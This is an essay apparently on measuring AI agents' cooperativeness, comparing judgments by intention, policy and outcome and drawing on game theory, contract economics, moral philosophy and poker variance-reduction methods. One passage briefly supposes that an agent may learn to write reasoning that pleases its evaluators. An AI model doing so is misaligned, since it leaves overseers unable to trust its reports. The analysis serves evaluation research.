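P(meant to cooperate | defected) = pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε))

Suppose an agent means to cooperate 95% of the time and noise flips one move in ten. In 1,000 rounds, it means to cooperate in 950, and noise turns 95 of these into defections. It means to defect in the other 50 and does so in 45. So 95 of the 140 defections we see, or about 68%, are accidents. By the same arithmetic, if an agent means to defect 95% of the time, about 68% of its cooperative moves are accidents.

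A defection is more likely than not to be an accident when p is greater than 1 − ε. Whether to forgive it therefore depends on the noise as well as the agent's reputation. If noise flips only one move in a hundred, the same agent's defection has a 16% chance of being an accident.

A single defection is weak evidence against a trusted agent, but repeated defections are much stronger evidence. Suppose we think there is a 95% chance that an agent always means to cooperate and a 5% chance that it always means to defect, and that one move in ten comes out as the opposite of what the agent intended. After one defection, the chance that it is a cooperator falls to 68%, and after a second in a row it falls to 19%. An evaluator who keeps excusing defections is therefore making a mistake.

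### Agents that infer what others want

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of inference into an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. The agent values its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by q, the probability it assigns to its partner also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. If it can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3, giving is worth 3q − 1, so it gives whenever q is above one third. It starts with q at one half, so it begins by cooperating.

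After each move by its partner, the agent works out how likely a selfish, an altruistic or a reciprocating partner would have been to make it, allowing for errors, and updates its beliefs about the partner. Refusing to give usually suggests that the partner is selfish. But if the agent has just refused to give, a reciprocator would have refused too, so the partner's refusal is weaker evidence of selfishness.

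Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave their agents a new problem every time, with different costs, benefits and numbers of options. Tit-for-tat cannot play such games because no option is labeled "cooperate". An agent can still use what it has learned about a partner's values, and this is the clearest strategic argument for judging intentions. In simulations where more successful types of player spread, selfish players did best if pairs met only once or twice, but Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type if pairs met three times or more. With nine meetings, they stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than about 30% of moves went wrong. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat broke down at error rates above 10%, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still did best at two to three times that rate.

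Bayesian Reciprocators were much more sensitive to errors in what they saw than to errors in their moves. In a version of the game where each pair met once while everyone else watched, cooperation could survive when more than 20% of moves went wrong, but selfish players took over once agents misperceived 7.5% of moves. An agent that misperceives a move has different evidence from the others but assumes that everyone saw the same thing. The Bayesian Reciprocator also considers only the partner types on its initial list, so it cannot correctly identify a partner whose aims are not on that list.

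Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, compared agents that infer what their partner meant with agents that take every executed move at face value. The agents that infer intentions know how often noise flips a move and gradually learn how the partner tends to respond. Mahadew and Shock report that these agents did better against tit-for-tat across the noise levels they tested. The gain was small in the trial runs they used to choose settings. With 10% noise, both players cooperated in 63% of rounds instead of 57%, and the average score was 2.57 points either way.

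When two of the inferring agents played each other, both cooperated in about 60% of rounds with 10% noise but in only 25% with 15% noise. The formula helps to explain why. After 500 rounds with 10% noise, each agent expected its partner to intend to cooperate 90.7% of the time following mutual cooperation. A defection then had a 52% chance of being an accident, just enough for the agent to forgive it. With 15% noise, the agents expected a cooperative intention only 76.1% of the time, and the chance of an accident was 36%. An agent that retaliates in this case is defecting on purpose. Its partner correctly recognizes this and retaliates too, and both come to expect less cooperation. Planning five rounds ahead makes this worse, because the chance of five cooperative intentions in a row is 0.907⁵ ≈ 0.61 with 10% noise but only 0.761⁵ ≈ 0.26 with 15%.

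This is awkward for the intention standard, which excludes luck that comes after a choice but not luck that shaped the choice itself. Someone who could read these agents' intentions perfectly would see that they meant many of their later defections, and would give both agents a low score. Yet the agents were built the same way in each run, and results near the threshold still varied widely, with some pairs cooperating and others not, because noise had changed what the agents were trying to do.

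An agent can also read intentions well without having good ones. Mahadew and Shock's agents learned to exploit an opponent that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. The agents' forgiving tendencies delayed the exploitation but did not prevent it.

### Good intentions and poor skill

A well-meaning agent that keeps failing is not much use to anyone. The GovSim agents that misjudged their catch left the lake just as empty as greedy ones would have. Charness and Levine point out that the workers in their experiment knew a coin had decided the result, and suspect that people would be less forgiving of a firm that failed through lack of effort or skill. In their hypothetical example, Bob does Alice a favour badly and she is then expected to go to some trouble to return it, which leaves her worse off than if he had never tried to help.

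Part of the answer is that intending to help involves more than wishing to. Kant held that a good will uses every means in its power. If Bob could easily have checked whether he was any good at the job and didn't bother, that is a reason to doubt how much he wanted to help Alice. An agent that never checks whether its help is working should be judged less favorably under the intention standard too. But this doesn't cover an agent that tries as hard as it can and still fails.

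For those agents, it helps to separate skill from intention because problems with each need different remedies. Suppose one agent always means to cooperate and another always means to defect, but both are so clumsy that 40% of their moves come out wrong. The first cooperates 60% of the time and the second 40%, which is not a large difference. If a developer then cuts their error rate to 5%, the figures become 95% and 5%. Greater skill makes the hostile agent a worse partner, so a developer has good reason to find out what an agent is trying to do before making it more capable.

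A company that needs an agent today would do better with a self-interested agent that cooperates 90% of the time under a contract than with a kind one that cooperates 60% of the time. If it scored agents only on their intentions, it would choose the kind one. It also needs to know how often each agent succeeds at what it is trying to do.

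## The case for judging by policies

The policy standard judges agents by the average effect their actions would have across many situations. This allows a comparison between a kind agent that often fails and a self-interested one that usually cooperates, which is hard to make on intentions alone. Good intentions count to the extent that they lead to helpful actions, and luck in any one run averages out.

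### Defining a cooperative policy

We can define a policy's cooperativeness as the average effect of its actions on others over a stated range of situations, partners and chance events:

C(π) = Σ P(s, b, e) × effect(π, s, b, e)

Here π is the policy, s a situation, b the partner's behaviour and e the chance events, such as execution noise. P is the probability of each combination of s, b and e, and the sum covers all combinations. The effect can be any measure of how others fare.

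In the dice game, the effect could be the money the Responder receives, which averages $1.33 with the fair die and $0.67 with the selfish one. A Roller who always picks the fair die scores 1.33. A Roller who picks the fair die only when someone is watching scores (1.33 + 0.67)/2 = 1 if someone watches half the time. You can't tell the two Rollers apart from a single roll that comes up as an even split, because the Responder gets $2 from either one.

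The evaluator also has to decide which chance events to include in the average. If an agent is clumsy, its errors should count because it will make them in every job. Failures caused by a faulty network in one laboratory should count only if customers will use the same network.

### What a single result adds

Suppose we know that a Roller always chooses the fair die. The Roller then rolls a 6 and keeps all the money. The chance of an even split next time is still 2/3. Once we know an agent's policy and the situation it faces, its past results don't help us predict what it will do. Anyone who trusts this Roller less because of the 6 will predict less accurately than someone who ignores the roll.

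This assumes that the policy stays the same. Tit-for-tat reacts to earlier moves, but its rule already covers those reactions, so we can still predict them. Retraining an agent on its results, however, gives it a new policy. Results can also teach us about the world. Tomasik notes that in the coin toss that affects chickens, the person tossing should begin to doubt that the coin is fair after enough heads in a row.

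Evaluators rarely know a policy completely, so results count as evidence about it. For example, a Responder who cannot see the die might think the Roller is equally likely to always use the fair die or always use the selfish one. An even split is twice as likely with the fair die, so seeing one raises the probability of a fair Roller from 1/2 to 2/3. Each further even split doubles the odds and each bad roll halves them. After five even splits and one bad roll, the odds are 2⁴ = 16 to 1 in favour of a fair Roller, a probability of about 94%. If the Responder then finds out which die the Roller always uses, the six rolls add no further evidence about the policy.

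How much a result should change our opinion of an agent depends on how much more likely that result was under one policy than under another. Simply averaging the agent's results ignores this.

### Holmström's informativeness principle

Economists studying pay faced the same problem. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) considered an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries, only a result that depends on both effort and luck. He asked when the employer should also use another signal, such as a supervisor's report.

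The answer is now called the informativeness principle. As Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, puts it, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries additional information about what the worker did, given the result already seen. If x is the result, y the signal and e the effort, the signal is worthless when

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

The left side is the probability of seeing x and y together at a given level of effort. Effort affects only the first factor on the right, so once the employer knows x, each value of y is as likely from a lazy worker as from a hard-working one.

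Suppose, for example, that a customer has burglary insurance, and that good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglars take. The customer should then pay a fixed amount after any break-in, as an incentive to fit good locks. The insurer should pay the rest, however large the loss, because the size of the loss is no further evidence of whether the customer fitted good locks.

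The same reasoning applies to the dice. Once the Responder has seen which die the Roller chose, the roll adds no information about the choice, so a Responder who wants to encourage fair choices should ignore the roll. Martin and Cushman's Responders did consider it when they could only reward or punish. By Holmström's reasoning, this made the Roller's income riskier without improving the incentive to choose fairly.

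When the employer cannot see the choice, the principle favours using results and other evidence too. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect. In Holmström's example, a repairer's machine breaks down after a given time. If the employer can tell which part failed, the best contract pays the repairer more when that part was outside the repairer's control than when it was one the repairer maintains. Other workers' results can help for the same reason. If every agent in a test fails on the same afternoon, a network fault is a more likely cause than all of them turning selfish at once.

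A better result can be evidence of a worse choice. Suppose hard work adds 1 to a worker's output and luck adds either 0 or 10. A hard worker produces 1 or 11, and a lazy one produces 0 or 10. A worker who produces 10 must therefore have been lazy, and one who produces 1 must have worked hard. An employer who paid more for 10 than for 1 would reward the lazy worker over the hard one. In Holmström's model with two levels of effort, pay instead rises with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under high effort divided by its probability under low effort.

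An evaluator who uses a score to train an agent, and cannot see the agent's choices, may have to keep penalizing results that were plainly unlucky. The employer in the model has the same problem. The employer knows that the contract will make the worker try hard, so a bad result must be bad luck, but the contract still has to pay less for it because otherwise the worker would have no reason to try. An evaluator who only wants to predict the agent can excuse unlucky results.

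*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes this result as widely believed to be the most robust in its field, but the principle needs changes before it applies to AI. Holmström's employer filters out luck because the worker dislikes risk, and could simply pay a worker who didn't mind risk according to results. With an AI agent, the better reason to filter out luck is that noisy rewards slow training. The principle also concerns one hidden choice, which we have to replace with a whole policy. And an agent that can shape the extra signals may make them useless. If it has learned to write reasoning that pleases evaluators, they may do better to look at its results.

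### Acts and dispositions

Philosophers also have reasons not to judge a choice by its result alone. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, even though she knows it will not have the best result.

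If a cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000, A has an expected value of about 8, while B and C each have (10 − 1,000)/2 = −495. Someone who judged by actual results would rate a doctor who guessed correctly above Jill, even though a doctor who routinely guessed would kill half of these patients.

Fred Feldman, who discusses the same case, denies that using expected value answers the complaint that nobody can put utilitarianism into practice. Calculating expected value properly requires a probability and a value for every possible result of every option, and most doctors don't have all of that information. This is less of a problem for scoring AI agents, because an evaluator can estimate an average by running the agent many times.

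Jackson's case concerns one decision, whereas Robert Adams, in "Motive Utilitarianism" (1976), judged patterns of motivation by how useful they are. His example is Jack, an art lover who is so excited by the cathedral at Chartres that he stays all day. He misses dinner and has to drive at night, which he hates, so staying for some of those hours did less good than leaving would have. But to leave on time, he would have had to care less about the cathedral and more about maximizing utility, and then he would have enjoyed the visit less. The most useful motives can therefore lead to acts that are not the most useful.

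Forgiving strategies in noisy games are similar. A forgiving player will sometimes overlook a deliberate defection, which an evaluator who judges each move separately will count as a mistake. Without forgiveness, the player would avoid that mistake but lose much of the cooperation. Adams's argument supports the policy standard only by analogy, because he was writing about motives, which can do good without affecting what anyone does, as Jack's enjoyment shows.

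Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) bears on cooperation more directly. Two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or leave it alone, and the total benefit depends on both choices:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each has done the best thing possible given what the other did, since pushing alone would have reduced the total from 6 to 0. But they would have got 10 if both had pushed. Regan proved that no theory that only specifies which acts to perform can guarantee that its followers achieve the best results open to them as a group. In his alternative, agents must be willing to cooperate with whoever else is willing, find out who that is, and then do their part in the best joint plan. To check whether Whiff is such an agent, we need to know what Whiff would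 have done if Poof had been ready to push, which we can learn from Whiff's policy but not from Whiff's act or its result.

David Gauthier reached a related view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by starting from self-interest. His "straightforward maximizer" always does whatever pays best given what others do. His "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people it expects to cooperate too, provided that the arrangement is fair and benefits it, and otherwise looks after itself. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximizers. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools one and exploits it. If everyone else ends up in mutual defection, the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives these averages:

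- Constrained maximizer: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward maximizer: 1 + 4rq

With r at one half, p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, the constrained maximizer earns 1.7 and the straightforward one 1.4. If q rises to 0.4, the figures become 1.6 and 1.8, and the straightforward maximizer does better. So whether an agent benefits from being willing to cooperate depends on how well others can read its policy.

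Critics reply that a disposition may be worth having even though acting on it is irrational once the other person has cooperated. This is a serious problem for Gauthier's theory of rationality, but it matters less for a cooperation score, because an evaluator only needs to know whether the agent actually keeps cooperating.

### Copies and replays

These arguments apply to people, but a person's policy is hard to observe because nobody can return Jill to the same morning a hundred times to see what she prescribes. With a language model, an evaluator can often come close to this by restoring the same conversation and running the model again. If an agent defects one time in ten, a single trial will usually not reveal it, but 30 independent replays have about a 96% chance of including at least one defection. The evaluator can also change one detail, such as whether Poof is ready to push, and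 see whether the agent's choice changes.

The same policy also runs in many places at once. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded to complaints that Claude 3 had become worse. In a comment that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Clinton wrote that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging model file and run the same software. He added that Anthropic had not changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

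If such a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, a million conversations will contain about 100 failures. Luck largely decides which customers suffer but has little effect on how many do. For a regulator or a developer, the policy's average result is therefore close to the actual result, and judging by outcomes or by policies leads to nearly the same conclusion. The two standards can still differ if something affects every copy at once. A false news report read by all copies of a trading agent could cause thousands of bad decisions on the same day, and averaging over the copies would not remove that bad luck.

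The copies also don't share memories, as *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* points out, and many exist only for one subtask, without knowing how it fits into the larger task. They share a rule but have different information and instructions. Watching one copy therefore tells us what another would do in a similar situation, but much less about what it would do in a different one.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. It describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions and needs send Claude messages. The document suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and asking which response would be best for all of them. It says Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user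 in a million could use them to harm others, and help with some harmless ones even if most of the people asking have bad intentions.

This is close to the definition of C(π), with the randomness coming from which user is asking. If answering would benefit 999 users by 1 each and let one other user do harm worth 10,000, its total effect is 999 − 10,000 = −9,001. Claude should refuse, even though refusing denies 999 harmless users a benefit. An evaluator who scored each conversation by its result would mark the better policy as wrong in 999 of the 1,000 conversations.

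However, Askell and colleagues advise Claude on how to decide and do not propose a way of scoring it. They describe its replies as "more like policies", which is a weaker claim than calling each reply a policy. They also care about more than behaviour, since the good values they hope for include "genuine care and ethical motivation".

### Who chooses the situations?

The definition of C(π) lets the evaluator choose P, and that choice can change the ranking. If the effect is the share of cooperative moves, we can compare tit-for-tat with an agent that cooperates 90% of the time whatever its partner does. Over 100 rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates 100% of the time with a constant cooperator and 1% of the time with a constant defector. If 95% of partners are cooperators and the rest are defectors, it averages 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 95%, which is higher than the other agent's 90%. If only half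 are cooperators, it averages 50.5%, which is far lower. Neither agent chose its partners, so the evaluator's choice of P seems to reintroduce luck in the circumstances an agent meets.

Defenders of the policy standard can answer that the evaluator gives every agent the same mixture of partners, whereas in ordinary records one agent may look better just because it met nicer partners. Others can also criticize and change a stated mixture. A company choosing an agent for a particular job has good grounds for picking one mixture over another, because it wants to know how the agent will behave with the company's own suppliers and customers. If it isn't sure who they will be, it can ask for separate scores, since "100% with cooperators and 1% with defectors" is more useful to it than an average of 50.5%.

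Judging by policies works well for choosing between agents for a known job. It does not justify calling one agent more cooperative than another in general, unless that agent does at least as well in every situation. It is also less helpful for holding an agent or its developer to account for a particular harm. The developer could point out that the situation was rare and that the agent behaves well in most others, but the injured party could fairly reply that rare situations were part of the job.

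### Same behaviour, different reasons

Two agents can also behave alike in every tested case and still have very different policies. With a partner who always cooperates, and without noise, tit-for-tat behaves exactly like an agent that always cooperates. So does an agent that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. If the partner defects once by accident, the unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating, tit-for-tat retaliates, and the unforgiving agent never cooperates again.

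These are different policies, and in principle an evaluator could tell them apart by testing more situations. But each round of a prisoner's dilemma can go four ways, so 100 rounds have 4¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁶⁰) possible histories. A policy has to cover all of them, and no evaluator will test more than a tiny fraction.

Knowing why an agent cooperates helps predict what it would do in untested situations, as it did with the two late suppliers. Someone who judges by policies therefore has good reason to look for evidence of intentions, even if the final score depends only on what the agent would do. In practice, this is a large concession to judging by intentions, because the untested situations may matter most.

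If two agents would act alike in every situation, their partners would have no reason to prefer one over the other. Kant would still give moral worth only to the agent that acted from duty. A defender of the policy standard can agree with him, since a cooperation score need not measure moral worth. The developer may still care about the agents' motives, because two agents with the same policy today may respond differently to further training.

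## How often outcome scores credit the wrong agent

An evaluator who cannot inspect an agent's policy has to infer it from results, and will sometimes rank two agents in the wrong order. In the dice game we can calculate exactly how often this happens, because we know the odds for both dice.

### Two Rollers

Suppose one Roller always chooses the fair die, F, and another always chooses the selfish die, S. An evaluator who sees only the results gives a point for every even split. After one roll each, there are three possibilities:

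- The selfish Roller scores higher if S gives an even split and F does not. The probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- They tie if both dice give an even split or neither does. The probability is 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9.
- The fair Roller scores higher with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

A single roll therefore ranks the two correctly less than half the time.

With ten rolls each, let X be the fair Roller's number of even splits and Y the selfish Roller's. It is easier to count the selfish Roller's other rolls, 10 − Y. Each roll of S has a 2/3 chance of not being an even split, which is the same as the chance that a roll of F is one. The sum Z = X + (10 − Y) therefore behaves like the number of successes in 20 independent trials, each with a 2/3 chance of success. The selfish Roller is ahead when Y is greater than X, which means that Z is at most 9. The binomial distribution gives the probability:

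P(wrong order) = Σ C(20, k) × (2/3)ᵏ × (1/3)²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.038, summing over k from 0 to 9

C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of 20. So after ten rolls each, the selfish Roller is still ahead 3.8% of the time, the two tie 5.4% of the time, and the fair Roller is ahead the other 90.8%.

Real agents may be much more alike than these two. If one die gave an even split 55% of the time and the other 45%, the worse die would be ahead after ten rolls each about 25% of the time. Reducing that to 3.8% would take nearly 150 rolls each.

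Having more candidates also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose a company tests one fair Roller and nine selfish ones, with ten rolls each, and hires whoever scores highest. The chance that at least one selfish Roller beats the fair one is about 19%, because any of the nine could get lucky.

### Reliability

When there are many agents to compare, we can ask how much of the variation in their scores comes from real differences between them. For an average over n runs, the answer is

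reliability = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(noise)/n)

The between-agent variance measures how much the agents' true averages differ. The noise variance measures how much one agent's results vary around its average. Reliability is 0 when luck explains all the differences between scores and 1 when it explains none of them.

Suppose half of a large group of Rollers always choose F and half always choose S. Their true averages, 2/3 and 1/3, are each 1/6 from the group mean of 1/2, so the between-agent variance is 1/36. A single roll of either die has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or 8/36. The reliability after n rolls is therefore n/(n + 8), which is 0.11 for one roll, 0.56 for ten and 0.9 for 72. Reliability is only 0.56 at ten rolls, even though the error rate is 3.8%, because half of all pairs in this group are two Rollers of the same type, whose scores differ only by luck.

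Reliability also depends on which agents are being compared. With the 55% and 45% dice, the formula gives a reliability of n/(n + 99) for n rolls, which is only 0.09 for ten rolls. A test that easily separates well-behaved agents from badly behaved ones may be useless for choosing between two well-behaved agents.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to coding agents that had to find and run published scientific models. They varied the agent's instructions, time limit, underlying model and other settings, and ran every combination five times. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished the job in some runs but not in others. That share was 18% for a set of astronomy questions and 72% for predicting how RNA folds. They concluded that comparing combinations reliably takes about five runs each. These agents worked alone, so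 a test of cooperation may well need more runs, because a second agent adds its own randomness.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses a similar ratio, the share of variance in an agent's scores that comes from differences between questions rather than inconsistency on the same question. On GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, the ratio ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. At 0.30, 70% of the variance came from the agent's inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same question. The ratio can help identify an erratic agent, but it doesn't measure how well a test separates one agent from another. A mixture of very easy and very hard questions would give a high ratio even if every agent were equally good.

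### Luck that more runs cannot remove

The formula assumes that luck is independent from run to run, which is false if every run uses the same partners. If half of all possible partners always cooperate and half always defect, tit-for-tat cooperates an average of 50.5% of the time over 100 rounds, far less than an agent that cooperates 90% of the time whatever its partner does. But if the evaluator picks one partner at random and gets a cooperator, tit-for-tat will score 100% and come out ahead in every game. Playing a thousand games with this partner will make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

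The chance of this mistake is 1/2 with one partner, 1/8 with three and 1/32 with five, because tit-for-tat comes out ahead only if every partner is a cooperator.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a version of the formula that covers this kind of luck. They studied scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. With partners in place of scaffolds, k partners and n games with each, it becomes

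reliability = σ²(agent) / (σ²(agent) + σ²(match)/k + σ²(noise)/(kn))

The match variance measures how much particular agents do unusually well or badly with particular partners. More games shrink only the last term, so even with infinitely many games, the match variance divided by k remains. If each agent also meets a different set of partners, differences in how pleasant those partners are add another term that shrinks only as k grows.

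This limit matters in practice. On the nine sets of tests they analysed most closely, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Even infinitely many extra tasks would have raised the reliabilities for models by at most 0.10, because each test used only two or three scaffolds. These figures don't apply to cooperation, since they come from tests of skills such as programming and web browsing, but the same algebra does. If an evaluator can run 1,000 games, ten games with each of 100 partners will measure an agent more reliably than 100 games with each of ten, provided that adding partners takes no extra resources and the new partners are as informative as the old ones.

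Bad luck that affects all agents equally is harmless for some purposes. If a harsh set of partners lowers every score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, so a company choosing the best agent is unaffected. But a regulator with a pass mark of 80% would wrongly fail every agent that deserved between 80% and 90%. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a guide to using language models to grade language learners, calculates one error for rankings and a larger one for absolute scores. It also warns that agreement between reruns supports conclusions only about that prompt and model. A cooperation score may therefore be stable across reruns only because the evaluator kept everything else the same.

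### Mistakes an agent could have prevented

The noise variance includes everything that makes one agent's results differ between runs, and the agent itself may cause some of that variation. Suppose two agents must each tell a partner how many fish they plan to take, over a network that loses one message in ten. The first sends its message once and fails 10% of the time. The second waits for a receipt and resends the message if none comes, so it fails only when the network loses both copies, or 1% of the time.

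An evaluator who excuses every failure that the network caused will give both agents 100%, so the careful agent will get no credit for checking. Averaging over many runs, with the network faults left in, gives the agent that doesn't check 90% and the careful agent 99%. Checking would have prevented nine of the first agent's ten percentage points of failure, and the remaining one was unavoidable.

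It is not always obvious who was careless. Wiedmann and colleagues found that prompting an agent to verify its answers had little effect on how it checked them, whereas giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. If an agent fails because nobody gave it a way to check for receipts, the developer could have prevented the failure more easily than the agent could.

### Skill and luck

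An evaluator who cannot do enough runs for luck to average out may be able to calculate the luck in each run and subtract it. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, start with two people who buy lottery tickets. Each picks their favourite numbers, and one wins a million dollars. Their choices were equally good, so the difference in their winnings is entirely luck.

To extend this to longer games, Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as an imaginary player called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature then picks what happens next, with fixed probabilities. They prove that the total reward from any run splits exactly into three parts:

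total reward = V + ΣA + ΣB

V is the average reward that a policy earns from the starting position. A is how much better the chosen action is, on average, than what the policy usually does. B is how much better nature's move turned out than the average for that action. (The full version also gives less weight to later rewards.)

If a Roller who always chooses S, the selfish die, gets an even split, worth 1, then V is 1/3, the average for that die. A is 0 because the Roller did what it always does. The remaining 2/3 is B, the part due to luck.

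The zero for skill can mislead. A Roller who always chooses F also has an A of 0, because its own habits set the standard. To compare two agents, the evaluator has to look at V or measure both agents against the same reference policy. Pan and Schölkopf's equation allows this, since the run can come from a different policy from the one that defines the average. With a reference policy that tosses a coin to choose the die, the average is 1/2 and the four cases look like this:

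| Die and result | V | Choice (A) | Luck (B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, even split | 1/2 | +1/6 | +1/3 | 1 |
| F, Roller takes all | 1/2 | +1/6 | −2/3 | 0 |
| S, even split | 1/2 | −1/6 | +2/3 | 1 |
| S, Roller takes all | 1/2 | −1/6 | −1/3 | 0 |

Without the luck column, the fair choice scores 2/3 and the selfish one 1/3 after a single roll, whatever the result.

The dice example is easy to split because we know the odds. In general, the split requires the probability of each chance event that could follow an action, and the average reward after that event. Pan and Schölkopf note that these are usually unknown, so their method learns both from recorded runs. A neural network sorts the possible chance events into a limited number of types, which keeps the calculation manageable. They designed the method to speed up training in simple video games, where a small error does little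 harm, but an error matters more when a company uses the split to decide which of two agents to hire.

Other agents' moves count as chance unless the evaluator models them separately. If a partner usually retaliates after a defection, the average loss from retaliation counts against the agent that defected, which seems right. But if the starting position includes the partner's character, drawing a hostile partner lowers V and is never counted as luck. The split therefore removes luck within a game but doesn't correct for bad luck in which game the agent gets. It also doesn't make the reward a measure of cooperation, because if the reward is the agent's own payoff, skilful exploitation counts as skill.

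### AIVAT

Poker researchers have long had to deal with luck because the cards can hide large differences between players. In 2015, the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open a hand), which professionals consider a huge margin. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) points out that even this result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

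Their method, the action-informed value assessment tool, begins with what a player actually won. For each chance event, such as dealing a card, it then adds a correction:

correction = estimated average value before the event − estimated value after it

The method lowers a player's score after a good card and raises it after a bad one. The average before the card is dealt uses the true odds, so these corrections average out to zero over many hands, and the result is right on average even if the estimates of value are poor.

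For example, suppose an evaluator wrongly values an even split at 0.6 and a roll where the Roller takes all at 0.2. For die S, the estimated average is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 1/3. After an even split, the corrected score is 1 + 1/3 − 0.6 = 0.73. If the Roller takes all, it is 0 + 1/3 − 0.2 = 0.13. The average is still 1/3, and the gap between a lucky and an unlucky roll has shrunk from 1 to 0.6. With the correct values, 1 and 0, every roll of S scores 1/3.

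AIVAT also corrects for the moves that good poker players choose at random. If the evaluator knows a player's probabilities, it can correct for these choices as it does for cards. AIVAT also averages over all the private cards the player could have held, because the opponent cannot see them and would have bet the same way whatever they were. It gives more weight to the cards with which the player was more likely to have acted as it did.

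In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, these steps cut the standard deviation of the results by about 68%. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many hands gave the same precision.

The evaluator has to know the odds of every chance event it corrects for, the strategy of at least one player and some estimate of how good each position is. Data from Pluribus, a program that played 10,000 hands against professionals, suggest how much knowing the strategy helps. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, compare several analyses of these hands, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

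| Method | Pluribus's result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | −70 | 88 |
| Correcting for cards only | −98 | 85 |
| AIVAT, using Pluribus's own strategy | +48 | 25 |

Pluribus lost on chips, but AIVAT showed that it was the better player and had been unlucky. Correcting only for the cards hardly helped, although a better estimate of each position's value might have helped more.

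Kim and Sandholm also found a way to misuse AIVAT, which is unbiased only if the evaluator fixes the value estimates before seeing the results. By tuning the estimates to the finished hands, they could produce overwhelming statistical evidence that each of the 14 players had won or, if they preferred, had lost. When they tuned the estimates to make the results look as precise as possible, all 14 players appeared to win by enormous margins, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. A company that chooses how to adjust for luck after seeing how its own agent did could make the same mistake without intending to cheat.

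AIVAT is better suited to AI agents than to people because the evaluator usually programs the test's chance events and can estimate how likely an agent was to choose each action by replaying its decisions. The method also works for any quantity that depends on how a game ends, so an evaluator interested in cooperation could apply it to the partner's payoff instead of the agent's own. It still measures how the agent does against the opponents it met. If they were unrepresentative, AIVAT will give a very precise estimate that doesn't show how the agent would do against typical opponents.

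### What a selfish agent would have done

Evaluators need a baseline even when they know the average exactly, because an agent might leave its partner with plenty out of generosity or because no agent in its position could have taken more. In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) therefore compare what an agent brought about with what a self-interested agent would have brought about in its place. They hold the other agents' behaviour fixed, which turns the game into a single-player decision problem, and solve it for the most selfish policy. The evaluator also chooses how far ahead and over how wide an area to count the effects.

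In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can be credited with the difference between the partner's payoff and what the partner would have received from a selfish player. If the partner cooperates in a single round, a selfish player would defect and leave them with 0, while a player who cooperates leaves them with 3 and gets credit for 3 points. If the partner instead plays tit-for-tat in a long repeated game, a selfish player who cared enough about later rounds would also cooperate, so cooperating earns no credit. The two scores measure different things, so an evaluator who publishes one should say how far ahead it looked.

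This comparison solves part of the partner problem. An agent gets no credit merely for meeting nice partners, because the imaginary selfish agent meets them too. The real agent also gets no credit for cooperating when its incentives would have secured cooperation anyway, as under a contract that makes defection unprofitable.

However, the evaluator needs a working model of the game and of how the other agents would have responded to moves that the agent never made. Predicting those responses is simple when the partner is scripted but involves guesswork when the partner is human. An agent that chooses at random can also score as generous, as it can on a count of cooperative moves. And if the evaluator compares a single actual result with the selfish agent's average, the score still includes all the luck in that result.

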